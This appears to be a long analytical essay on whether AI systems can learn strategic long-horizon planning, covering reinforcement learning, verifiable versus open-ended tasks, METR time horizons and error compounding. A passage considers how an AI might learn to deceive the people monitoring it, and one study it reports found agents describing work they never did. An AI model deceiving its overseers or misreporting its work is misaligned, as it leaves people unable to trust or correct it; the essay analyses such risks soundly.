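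An AI could do the same with many more possibilities, giving each to a separate process and combining the results. According to a newspaper report that the intelligence agencies have neither confirmed nor denied, superforecasters were about 30% more accurate than professional analysts with access to secret information. This gives Ruthenis's side some support, but intelligence analysts often never learn whether they were right, so their experience may teach them little. The superforecasters also had plenty of forecasting experience, having received scores for hundreds of predictions, although they lacked experience of Arafat's politics.

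### What experience supplies

Hands-on experience can supply facts about a domain, practised skill, and knowledge of one's own reliability. An AI could replace some of these with reasoning much more easily than others.

**Facts about the domain.** In one study that Kahneman and Klein describe, nurses in an intensive care unit for newborn babies could often tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using. Some of the signs had never appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of those in adults, so someone who reasoned from textbooks about adults would have got them wrong. The researchers wrote the signs down and could then teach them to new nurses. Someone has to discover facts like these through experience,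 but a planner can then learn them from that person.

Chess masters can recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to learn. Ruthenis's argument is most convincing for this kind of practised skill. A machine that already knows how a domain works can practise in simulation, as AlphaZero did, or make up for missing habits by reasoning faster. Simulated practice is less useful against people, because the skill it builds is only as good as the machine's model of how they behave.

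Sotala retells a case from Klein's research that shows how closely skill depends on such a model. A firefighting crew was spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed just after they left. The real fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. He first attributed his decision to extrasensory perception, but later realised that the room had been too hot and too quiet, and that the fire had not reacted to water as a kitchen fire should. He knew what a normal fire was like well enough to notice that this one was different before he knew the cause.

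Kahneman and Klein conclude that people's confidence in their judgments is a poor guide to accuracy, because it often reflects how consistent the evidence is rather than how good it is. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell how well each would do. He remained just as sure after results from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless. Kahneman and Klein recommend judging reliability by how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the person has had to learn it.

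An AI can get some of this knowledge without acting in the world. In Yudkowsky's story, teachers show gifted students the first 32 rows of a picture and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. An AI could test itself this way on historical events it had not read about. But such a test measures its reliability only on similar questions. Kahneman and Klein observe that most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail.

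A system with an excellent record of predicting elections or share sales would therefore not know how far to trust its judgement about deceiving the people who monitor it. It could study cases in which people deceived one another, but its overseers would watch for different signs and use different tools. It would have to try deceiving them to find out how good it was, and its first mistakes might alert them.

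## What trial-and-error training teaches and what it leaves out

An AI that has never run a company or a campaign still starts with a great deal of experience, mostly other people's. How much it gains of its own depends on how its developers train it.

### How a model acquires its skills

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a vast body of text. A history of the airline industry might contain the sentence "The company cut its fares, and its main rival matched them." If the model gives "matched" a low probability, the training program adjusts the model's internal settings to make the word slightly more probable in similar sentences. The model gradually learns grammar and also what rivals tend to do after a price cut. It learns the latter from the written accounts of people who cut prices or watched others do it.

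Developers then apply reinforcement learning. In one common version, the model attempts the same problem several times, and a program scores each attempt and compares the score with the average:

push on every step in an attempt = score of the attempt − average score

Suppose the model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and gets two right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average score is 0.25. Training then weights every step in an attempt by that attempt's score minus the average, so steps in the two correct attempts become more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and steps in the other six become less likely, with a weight of −0.25.

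If all eight attempts fail, every adjustment is zero, so the model learns nothing from them. On a task where only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, this happens 92% of the time. The method also doesn't distinguish decisive steps from pointless ones in the same solution. This does little harm if the model can make a very large number of attempts, because pointless steps appear about as often in failures as in successes.

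The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning works best where the environment and possible actions are well defined and the system can interact with the environment on a large scale. Elsewhere, developers often train agents to imitate recorded expert demonstrations, which is cheaper and avoids dangerous experiments. But *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) points out that agents trained this way learn only from situations the experts thought to include.

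### A million possible strategies

Strategy is a poor fit for trial-and-error training. A plan with ten steps and four options at each has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. If only one works, a planner that gets feedback only at the end may have to try them all. With a reliable signal at the halfway point, it could find the right first half before starting on the second, and would need at most 4⁵ + 4⁵ = 2,048 attempts. With a signal after every step, it would need at most 40.

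A computer can check many formal proofs in seconds. At one attempt per second, the full search takes 12 days, and the halfway signal cuts it to 34 minutes. If each attempt is a business strategy that takes a year to play out, the full search takes more than a million years, and the halfway signal cuts it to about 1,500. A company can abandon a bad first half after six months, but it can't go back to a saved position as a computer can, so it has to repeat the first half each time it wants to try a different second half.

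No real planner searches this blindly. Pretraining makes trial and error practical by letting a model draw on other people's experience. If the model has learned to dismiss two of the four options at each step, only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences remain, or 64 attempts with the halfway signal. But if it has learned to dismiss the right move, it will never find the answer.

Real strategies also succeed or fail partly by luck, which makes it hard to attribute the result to any one decision. If a decision raises a company's chance of success from 50% to 55%, it takes about 1,600 attempts with that decision and 1,600 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A program that plays Go against itself can easily play that many games, but no executive launches that many companies.

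More frequent signals help only if they are reliable. A company that judges its progress by market share may be winning customers with discounts that will bankrupt it. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model on similar traps. The model had to follow links through a database of facts, and some links looked best at the time but led away from the answer. When it scored each link on its own, it often took a trap at the first step and rarely recovered. It did much better when it simulated where each link would lead before choosing. The main experiments used a small model from 2024, so the error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The simulation also relied on the test to supply an accurate account of what each action would lead to, which a strategist seldom has.

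In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on AI agents and long tasks. They found that developers learn less from a single final score as tasks get longer, and that researchers have responded by scoring individual steps. Chen and colleagues warn that the step scores used in training and those used in testing may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If those assumptions are wrong, a system could pass its tests without being good at the task.

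### What the mathematics results show

In mathematics, feedback is quick and reliable. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

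Progress since then has been very fast. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, writes that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and won gold at the math Olympiad in 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar Millennium Prize question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Patel adds that AI systems have produced hundreds of other important results that leading researchers had pursued for decades.

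A long proof, like a strategic plan, reaches a distant goal through many steps that depend on one another, and nobody knows beforehand which route will work. The results are therefore strong evidence against two common doubts about AI planners, that they can't sustain a long chain of reasoning and that they can't go beyond what people have already written.

They are much weaker evidence about strategy as a whole. A theorem doesn't change when someone tries to prove it, and a system can discard a thousand failed proofs with almost no consequences. Some parts of strategy resemble mathematics in these ways. An attack on a computer system either works or fails, and an attacker can often rehearse it on a copy. We should therefore expect training to produce skill at hacking sooner than skill at holding a coalition together for five years.

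Even within mathematics, AI has succeeded mostly where answers can be checked quickly. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Training a system to do this is hard because nobody can promptly score a new field. Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, discussed how it can take a century to find out whether a conceptual breakthrough was worthwhile. Patel's answer to Ord is that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability. That is a good answer when someone else has already posed the problem, but strategists usually have to work out which problem to solve.

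### The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, whose results people can check quickly and reliably, and its performance on open-ended ones. Despite this gap, they expect AI to keep improving quickly.

Their main evidence is a study of AI agents doing AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and a further budget for experiments. The papers' human authors then graded what the agents wrote. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

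The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, so lack of feedback doesn't fully explain the result. The reviewers identified many of the faults that the human graders later found, and in dozens of rounds they didn't recommend acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Unlike a score, a written criticism requires the agent to work out what to do differently, which takes the kind of judgement that scored training may never have taught.

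Two other evaluations from October 2026 had similar results. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to papers by scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 follow-ups met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Agents can verify a method by measuring its improvement, but each experiment used expensive computing time.

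The gap does not separate digital tasks from real-world ones. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. A person had to step in once, after the agent forgot where it had stored some login details. The task took many steps and involved an outside company, but it had a clear endpoint.

These studies firmly establish that a gap existed in 2026, but not that it is growing. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and one experiment had similar results when repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol, but developers have since released stronger models. To show that the gap is growing, researchers would have to repeat such tests over time, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do.

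### Why Patel changed the forecast

Patel concluded from the mathematics results that superintelligence is much closer than it had seemed. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said it was at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel (2026) says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that current AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that the exceptions are tasks with plenty of verifiable measures of success. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do the work of Patel's video editor. Patel does not argue that a system good at proofs will also be good at politics. The forecast that AI could improve AI very quickly depends on AI research being unusually like the mathematics that current systems do well. Researchers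 can test a new training method by how accurately the resulting model predicts text it hasn't seen. Methods devised for one purpose also often work for many others. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, started out as a way to improve translation.

The AI researcher Cindy Wu objected that this leaves out most of the work, which is turning vague goals into measures that a system can pursue without gaming them. Patel replied that good general measures exist, such as how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen. That would be useful for strategy too, because it tests learning from little experience. But the score in a video game is available immediately, so a system could do very well on this measure and still learn slowly from campaigns that take years.

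Other forecasters disagree about the timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If Patel is right, the poor strategic ability of today's systems is reassuring for only a few years. But better strategists would then depend on new learning methods, and progress in mathematics alone would not be a sign that they had arrived.

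### Can a system trained on the past originate a strategy?

Some management scholars doubt that more of the current kind of training would ever be enough. In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue that AI predicts from past data and so tends to imitate, while people can form a theory that the data don't yet support and then run experiments to test it. They use the example of powered flight. Around 1900, eminent scientists had good evidence that a heavier-than-air machine would never carry a person. The Wright brothers believed one could, divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and generated the data they needed. On this view, a system trained on everything written before 1900 would have made the same prediction as the scientists.

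Felipe Csaszar, Harsh Ketkar and Hyunjin Kim reached a more favourable conclusion the same year in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*. Using material from a start-up accelerator and a start-up competition, they found that language models could generate and evaluate business strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. This is good evidence that a model trained on past text can produce a competent plan for a company it has never encountered. But the comparison relied on people's judgements of written plans, and a plan that impresses investors may still fail. Most entrepreneurs' plans aren't very original, so a model could match them without the originality the Wright brothers showed.

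Later evidence suggests that Felin and Holweg were right that AI has a weakness, but that it lies in testing and pursuing ideas rather than in proposing them. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested proposed research directions very close to those of the human researchers, whose work they had never seen. One of the two papers got its highest mark, 3 out of 4, for originality. But the agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Besides original ideas, the Wright brothers needed the persistence to keep building gliders after disappointing results.

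AI can originate at least some strategies. Silver and Sutton note that AlphaZero discovered fundamentally new strategies in chess and Go, and that people have since changed how they play. AlphaZero didn't learn from human games, so the argument that AI can't originate strategy because it learns from past data doesn't apply to it. That argument applies best to systems that learn mainly by imitation, and developers are trying to make their systems rely less on imitation.

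### Ways to supply the missing experience

Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, largely agree with Felin and Holweg about the limits of human data. They observe that an AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have attributed physical events to spirits. They propose that agents instead learn from long streams of their own actions and the results, in what they call the "era of experience".

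A key part of the proposal is the grounded reward, a score based on an action's consequences. An agent would judge a cake recipe by whether people enjoyed the cake, rather than by an expert's opinion of the recipe. A company's agent could use profit or sales as its reward. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent rewarded only for human judges' advance approval can't discover strategies those judges fail to appreciate. This matters in strategy because a bold plan may look foolish until it works.

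Grounded rewards don't need a judge, but they can still arrive late and be hard to attribute to particular decisions. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent working on global warming could be rewarded according to measured levels of carbon dioxide. Those levels change slowly and depend on the whole world's emissions, so one agent could learn almost nothing from them about whether it had acted well on a given day. Resting heart rate, which they suggest for a health assistant, is a much better signal because it responds to one person's habits within weeks, and profit is somewhere between the two.

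The evidence for the approach comes mainly from games and mathematics, and Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind did not progress from simulations to open-ended reality. Investors are betting that new ones will. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that Silver's company, which hopes to build superintelligence with the methods behind game-playing AI, is valued at $5 billion. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton wants to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

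Developers could also give agents more practice in simulated companies or negotiations, where a simulated year might take minutes. This would solve the problem of delay, but the simulation would still need real data. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and the researcher Khurram Javed argue that the world is too complex for any simulator. This is a reason not to rely on simulation for everything, but a crude simulation may still be a good way to teach an agent to avoid running out of cash.

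*Agent Learning via Early Experience* describes how an agent can learn without any score by trying its own actions and training on the results. An agent that cut prices in several markets could learn how rivals respond even if nobody told it whether the cuts were wise. This would improve the world model that the lookahead method of Wang and colleagues requires, but the agent would still need a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones.

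Human strategists also learn on the job. Continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills after the main training has ended without losing old ones, remains a serious weakness of AI in late 2026. Patel has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive at real work because they lack basic learning abilities. An agent can write notes and consult them later, but this doesn't change the habits it acquired in training. If developers keep training a model on new tasks, it may forget how to do earlier ones. Sutton and Javed believe this problem is entirely solvable.

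Even a model that never forgot anything would need a way to identify which of its experiences to imitate. *Echo* (2026) observes that agents collect enormous amounts of experience as they work, but that nothing automatically reveals whether an action achieved the real goal. It proposes learning from the way users refine the agent's work. This could help an ordinary business assistant a great deal, but an AI plotting against its users couldn't ask them to correct its plans.

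*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compares how people and agents learn unfamiliar games over repeated attempts. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. The best student did better than an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 in two games and worse in two others. In one of the games where the agent did better, players had to discover hidden rules. Successful agents wrote programs to infer the rules and then checked their predictions, while some students tested less or stopped testing, perhaps because of the effort. However, agents tended to repeat what had already worked. The similarity between one attempt and the next averaged 0.66 for agents and 0.54 for people. Repeating a good method is sensible in a game with fixed rules, but it is riskier against a rival who studies your moves.

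## Why long plans fail and how errors are corrected

A long plan can fail because the plan was bad or because whoever carried it out made a mistake. A bad planner needs to look further ahead or learn more about the situation, while someone who keeps making mistakes in carrying out a good plan needs to work more reliably or notice the mistakes in time to correct them. A low success rate on long tasks doesn't show which of these is the problem.

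### How small error rates add up

Suppose a plan has 100 steps, errors are independent, and a single uncorrected error ruins everything. If each step goes right 99% of the time, the chance that the whole plan succeeds is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

At 99.9% per step, it is 0.90. Over 1,000 steps, the same two reliabilities give 0.004% and 37%.

A planner can get from the first figure to the second without making fewer mistakes. If it errs at 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine errors in ten before they do any harm, only 0.1% of steps leave damage behind. With n steps, an error rate e and a share c of errors repaired,

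chance of success = (1 − e × (1 − c))ⁿ

A second check would raise the chance of completing 100 steps to 99% if it independently caught nine in ten of the remaining errors, but it would add nothing if it missed the same errors as the first. An agent that checks its own work is especially prone to this, because the misunderstanding that caused an error can also keep the agent from noticing it. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it unless they get outside information about what went wrong, such as a test result.

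Many mistakes in real plans don't matter, so the risk of failure can be lower than this arithmetic suggests. It can also be higher, because some mistakes can't be repaired even by someone who notices them at once. A company that threatens a supplier, for example, can't take the threat back the way it could fix a typo on its website.

### A half-life for AI agents

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gives AI agents the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human working time, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures how hard the task is, not how long the agent works, which is usually several times less than a person would need.

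Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for the way success falls with length. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, however far it has already got, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

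where h is the 50% horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. If a task is twice as long, the chance of success is squared. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to complete a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also predicts how much shorter a task has to be for the agent to succeed 80% of the time. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives

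t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

or about a third of the 50% horizon. As a check, three stretches with an 80% chance each have a 51% chance of all going right.

The measured ratios are lower than the half-life model predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the data were. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (2025) gives METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR study that introduced the measure, put 80% horizons at between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizons. The half-life model overestimates the ratio each time, so it makes agents look more reliable on shorter tasks than they are.

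Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, adopts a curve with one more parameter, k:

S(t) = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

With k = 1, this is the old model. With k below 1, the success rate falls more steeply at first and more slowly later. Estimates of k are about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows the effect of k for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

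| | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 80% success | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| Longest task with 99% success | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Success on an 80-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 400-hour task | 0.1% | 6% |

The 99% row is very uncertain. Ord points out that METR's own curve fits the data about as well and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. This uncertainty matters for strategy because a plan that allows only one attempt needs reliability near 99%.

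### Do agents get safer as they go?

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a falling failure rate in METR's curves, however precisely measured, can't show that an agent that survives the first day of a long plan is less likely to fail on the second. The short and long tasks are different tasks, and some are harder per hour than others.

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance in each hour of a hard one, and half the tasks of every length are easy. It will fail 27.5% of one-hour tasks. Nearly all its successes on ten-hour tasks will be on easy ones, so its success rate on eleven-hour tasks will be only about 5% lower. The hourly failure rate seems to drop from 27.5% to 5%, even though no task becomes safer as the agent works on it. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

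METR's data suggest that tasks differ a lot in how hard they are for an AI. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had had an even chance on every task, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks, instead of two thirds.

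An agent can correct random slips by retrying until it succeeds, provided that it can recognise success. But on a third of these tasks, retrying didn't help GPT-5 at all. It was missing some skill or idea that the task required, which is closer to a fault in planning or knowledge than to a slip.

### METR's newest measurements

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's results with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and early 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

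The exact lengths are imprecise. METR's earlier set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 40 hours into 17 or 92.

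Multiplying a task's length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes a human. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

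The bigger doubt concerns the kind of task the horizon covers. METR's standard tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check whether a model has succeeded. The November update also included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports much weaker results on those. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A working week is therefore a good estimate of how much checkable software work a model can do, but it probably greatly overestimates how far ahead a model can plan a negotiation.

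### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied execution alone by giving a model the whole plan and every fact it needed. The model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

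All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. That means an average accuracy of about 95% per turn or less, so its accuracy must have dropped over those turns.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the growing transcript was confusing the model or its earlier mistakes were causing new ones. They rewrote the transcript so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect after an error-free transcript, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. They call this effect self-conditioning. Pretraining is a plausible cause, because the most likely continuation of a list full of mistakes is another mistake. People, by contrast, usually get better at a repetitive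 task with practice.

Making models bigger didn't remove the effect, and asking them to check their answers didn't remove it completely. But Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering didn't show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Reasoning also made much longer chains of steps possible. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors are independent, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps and Gemini about one in 540. Both are more than 99.8% accurate per step, so a test of single steps would hardly distinguish them, but GPT-5 could complete 18 times as many steps. Small gains in reliability can therefore matter a lot to a long plan.

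Adding numbers is a very simple kind of execution because there is only one right next step, and the model never has to decide whether the plan still makes sense. Sinha and colleagues say that success at it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

Zhao found that making a task longer can also make a model less accurate on its early steps. The task was a chain of small calculations, each using the result of the one before, and each 24-step chain was also the first half of a 48-step chain. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and very little from asking for more answers. Another small model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when the chain grew from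 48 steps to 96. For these models, at least, a long task is harder than its parts done separately, and showing the agent only the material it needs for the current part should help.

### When the best-looking first step is a trap

Perfect execution doesn't help if the plan is bad. Suppose a small software company can either sell an exclusive licence to a large customer or build its own product. Profits are in millions of dollars.

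| First step | Year 1 profit | Options in year 2 | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the exclusive licence | 3 | Renew it (1) or let it lapse (0) | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Build its own product | 1 | Launch it (8) or sell it to a rival (2) | 1 + 8 = 9 |

A planner that always takes the step with the highest immediate profit will sell the licence, because selling earns 3 in the first year and the alternative earns 1. It ends up with 4, and nothing it does in the second year can raise that to 9. A planner that looks one step ahead starts from the second year. It picks the best option on each branch, adds the first-year profit, and compares the totals, 4 and 9.

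In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang and colleagues prove three general results that this example illustrates. First, choosing the step that looks best can do arbitrarily badly. If launching the product earned 8,000 instead of 8, the short-sighted planner would still sell the licence, because it never looks at the launch. Second, keeping several options open does not necessarily help. If ten customers offered similar licences, a planner that kept only the ten most profitable first steps would discard the product. Third, looking one step ahead is enough to find the best plan in some situations, including this one.

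Their experiments suggest that a wrong first choice causes most of the failures. The short-sighted method did about as well as lookahead when they forced the model to take the right first step, and every method failed when they forced it into a trap. A small model with 8 billion parameters often did better with lookahead than the much larger GPT-4o did without it.

The proofs describe the worst case and do not assume that a step's score reflects what comes later. An experienced manager, however, may distrust exclusive licences on instinct and give this one a low score without working through the table. That instinct is amortised optimisation, the stored result of many earlier decisions. A reasoning model can also write out the consequences of each option before it chooses, which is a form of lookahead. So the paper shows that planning fails when the planner ignores the future, but not that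 step-by-step reasoning always ignores it.

Lookahead also depends on an accurate world model. Suppose the launch earns 8 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Building the product is then better than selling the licence only if the launch has more than a 37.5% chance of success, since 1 + 8 × 0.375 = 4. A company that believes the chance is 80% will expect a total of 7.4. If the true chance is 20%, it will get 2.6 on average, which is less than the short-sighted planner's 4. Wang and colleagues propose a method that reduces such losses by committing only to the next step and then planning again. After a year of building, the company might discover how weak the market is and sell to the rival, for a total of 3. That is better than 2.6, but the company can no longer sell the licence.

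### What goes wrong as tasks get longer

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied failures in more realistic tasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs in which agents based on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models browsed websites, operated computers, queried databases and controlled simulated robots. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions that could complete it. Buying wireless headphones for less than $200, for example, takes eight. They made tasks longer by adding steps that no agent could skip, or by combining several tasks into one.

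As tasks grew longer, two kinds of failure became the most common. Agents made planning errors, such as deleting a database backup before they had finished copying the data, and they forgot things, including conditions they had to respect throughout the task. The task length at which agents began to fail varied widely. A robot that reliably moved one block could fail completely when it had to do three things in a row, while web agents handled the same number of steps well.

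The classification is less reliable than one might expect from the number of runs. Another language model sorted the failures, and the researchers compared its labels with human labels on only 40 runs. Agreement between the human experts was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so even people often disagreed about why a run had failed. A single failure could also have several causes. Still, the result fits well with what Sinha and colleagues found. Once a model rarely makes mistakes on individual steps, most of the remaining failures will come from bad plans and lost information.

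Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in a consistent way or a scattered one. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that outputs 120 every time has a squared error of 400, all of it from bias. A model that outputs 80 half the time and 120 the other half has the same squared error, but all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance the model's incoherence, and found it rose as models spent longer reasoning and acting. More capable models were not reliably more coherent, and in several settings they were less so.

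If this holds for strategy, a system that fails on a very long plan is more likely to become confused than to pursue the wrong goal consistently. This makes deliberate plots somewhat less worrying. But incoherence measures only what share of the error is scattered, so a model that rarely fails is a good planner even if its few failures are completely scattered. Scattered errors are also the easiest to correct, because averaging or voting over many attempts cancels them out. In the example, averaging the second model's answers gives exactly 100, while averaging the first model's still gives 120. Averaging works for estimates and drafts, but not for actions an agent can take only once.

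### What made correction possible in 2026

Even so, agents completed some very long projects in 2026. OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, far longer than a chain of steps would be likely to continue without failing if errors went uncorrected. METR's week-long software tasks also involve many steps where something can go wrong.

A rough calculation shows how a team of agents can complete a long proof even when most of their attempts are wrong. Suppose the proof consists of 50 smaller results, and each attempt at one of them has a 10% chance of being right. A single agent that tried each result once would have practically no chance of completing the proof. But if a program can check every attempt perfectly, the team can retry each result until it is right, which takes about ten attempts per result on average, or 500 in all. With up to 100 attempts at each result,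 the chance of completing the proof is 99.9%.

Now suppose the checker mistakenly accepts 5% of the wrong attempts. The first attempt it accepts for any result is then right only 69% of the time:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.69

The chance that all 50 accepted results are right is 0.69⁵⁰, or about one in a hundred million. Adding agents would not help, because the team would only take less time to produce wrong answers that pass the check. Better checking would help a team of this kind far more.

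Proofs and software have good checks and failures that do little harm, and they can also be divided into parts. A team can save each correct part and build on it, so a mistake in one part doesn't spoil the others. Different agents can work on different parts, which keeps each agent's chain of steps short. METR points out that solving a thousand one-hour problems isn't a thousand-hour task, because the problems don't depend on one another. Its example of a long task is debugging a complicated system in which every repair reveals a new problem. Large projects usually combine independent and dependent problems, so the total amount of work can make them seem like longer plans than they are.

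The agents have also improved. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. METR's researchers read samples of failed runs and found that GPT-4 tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked, while a newer model was much more likely to try something else. Even the newer agents struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information they hadn't been given. Chen and colleagues add that the software around a model, which handles its memory, tools and retries, often limits task length more than the model does. An agent could therefore get better at long tasks without any change to its model.

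### Whether the limits shrink with capability

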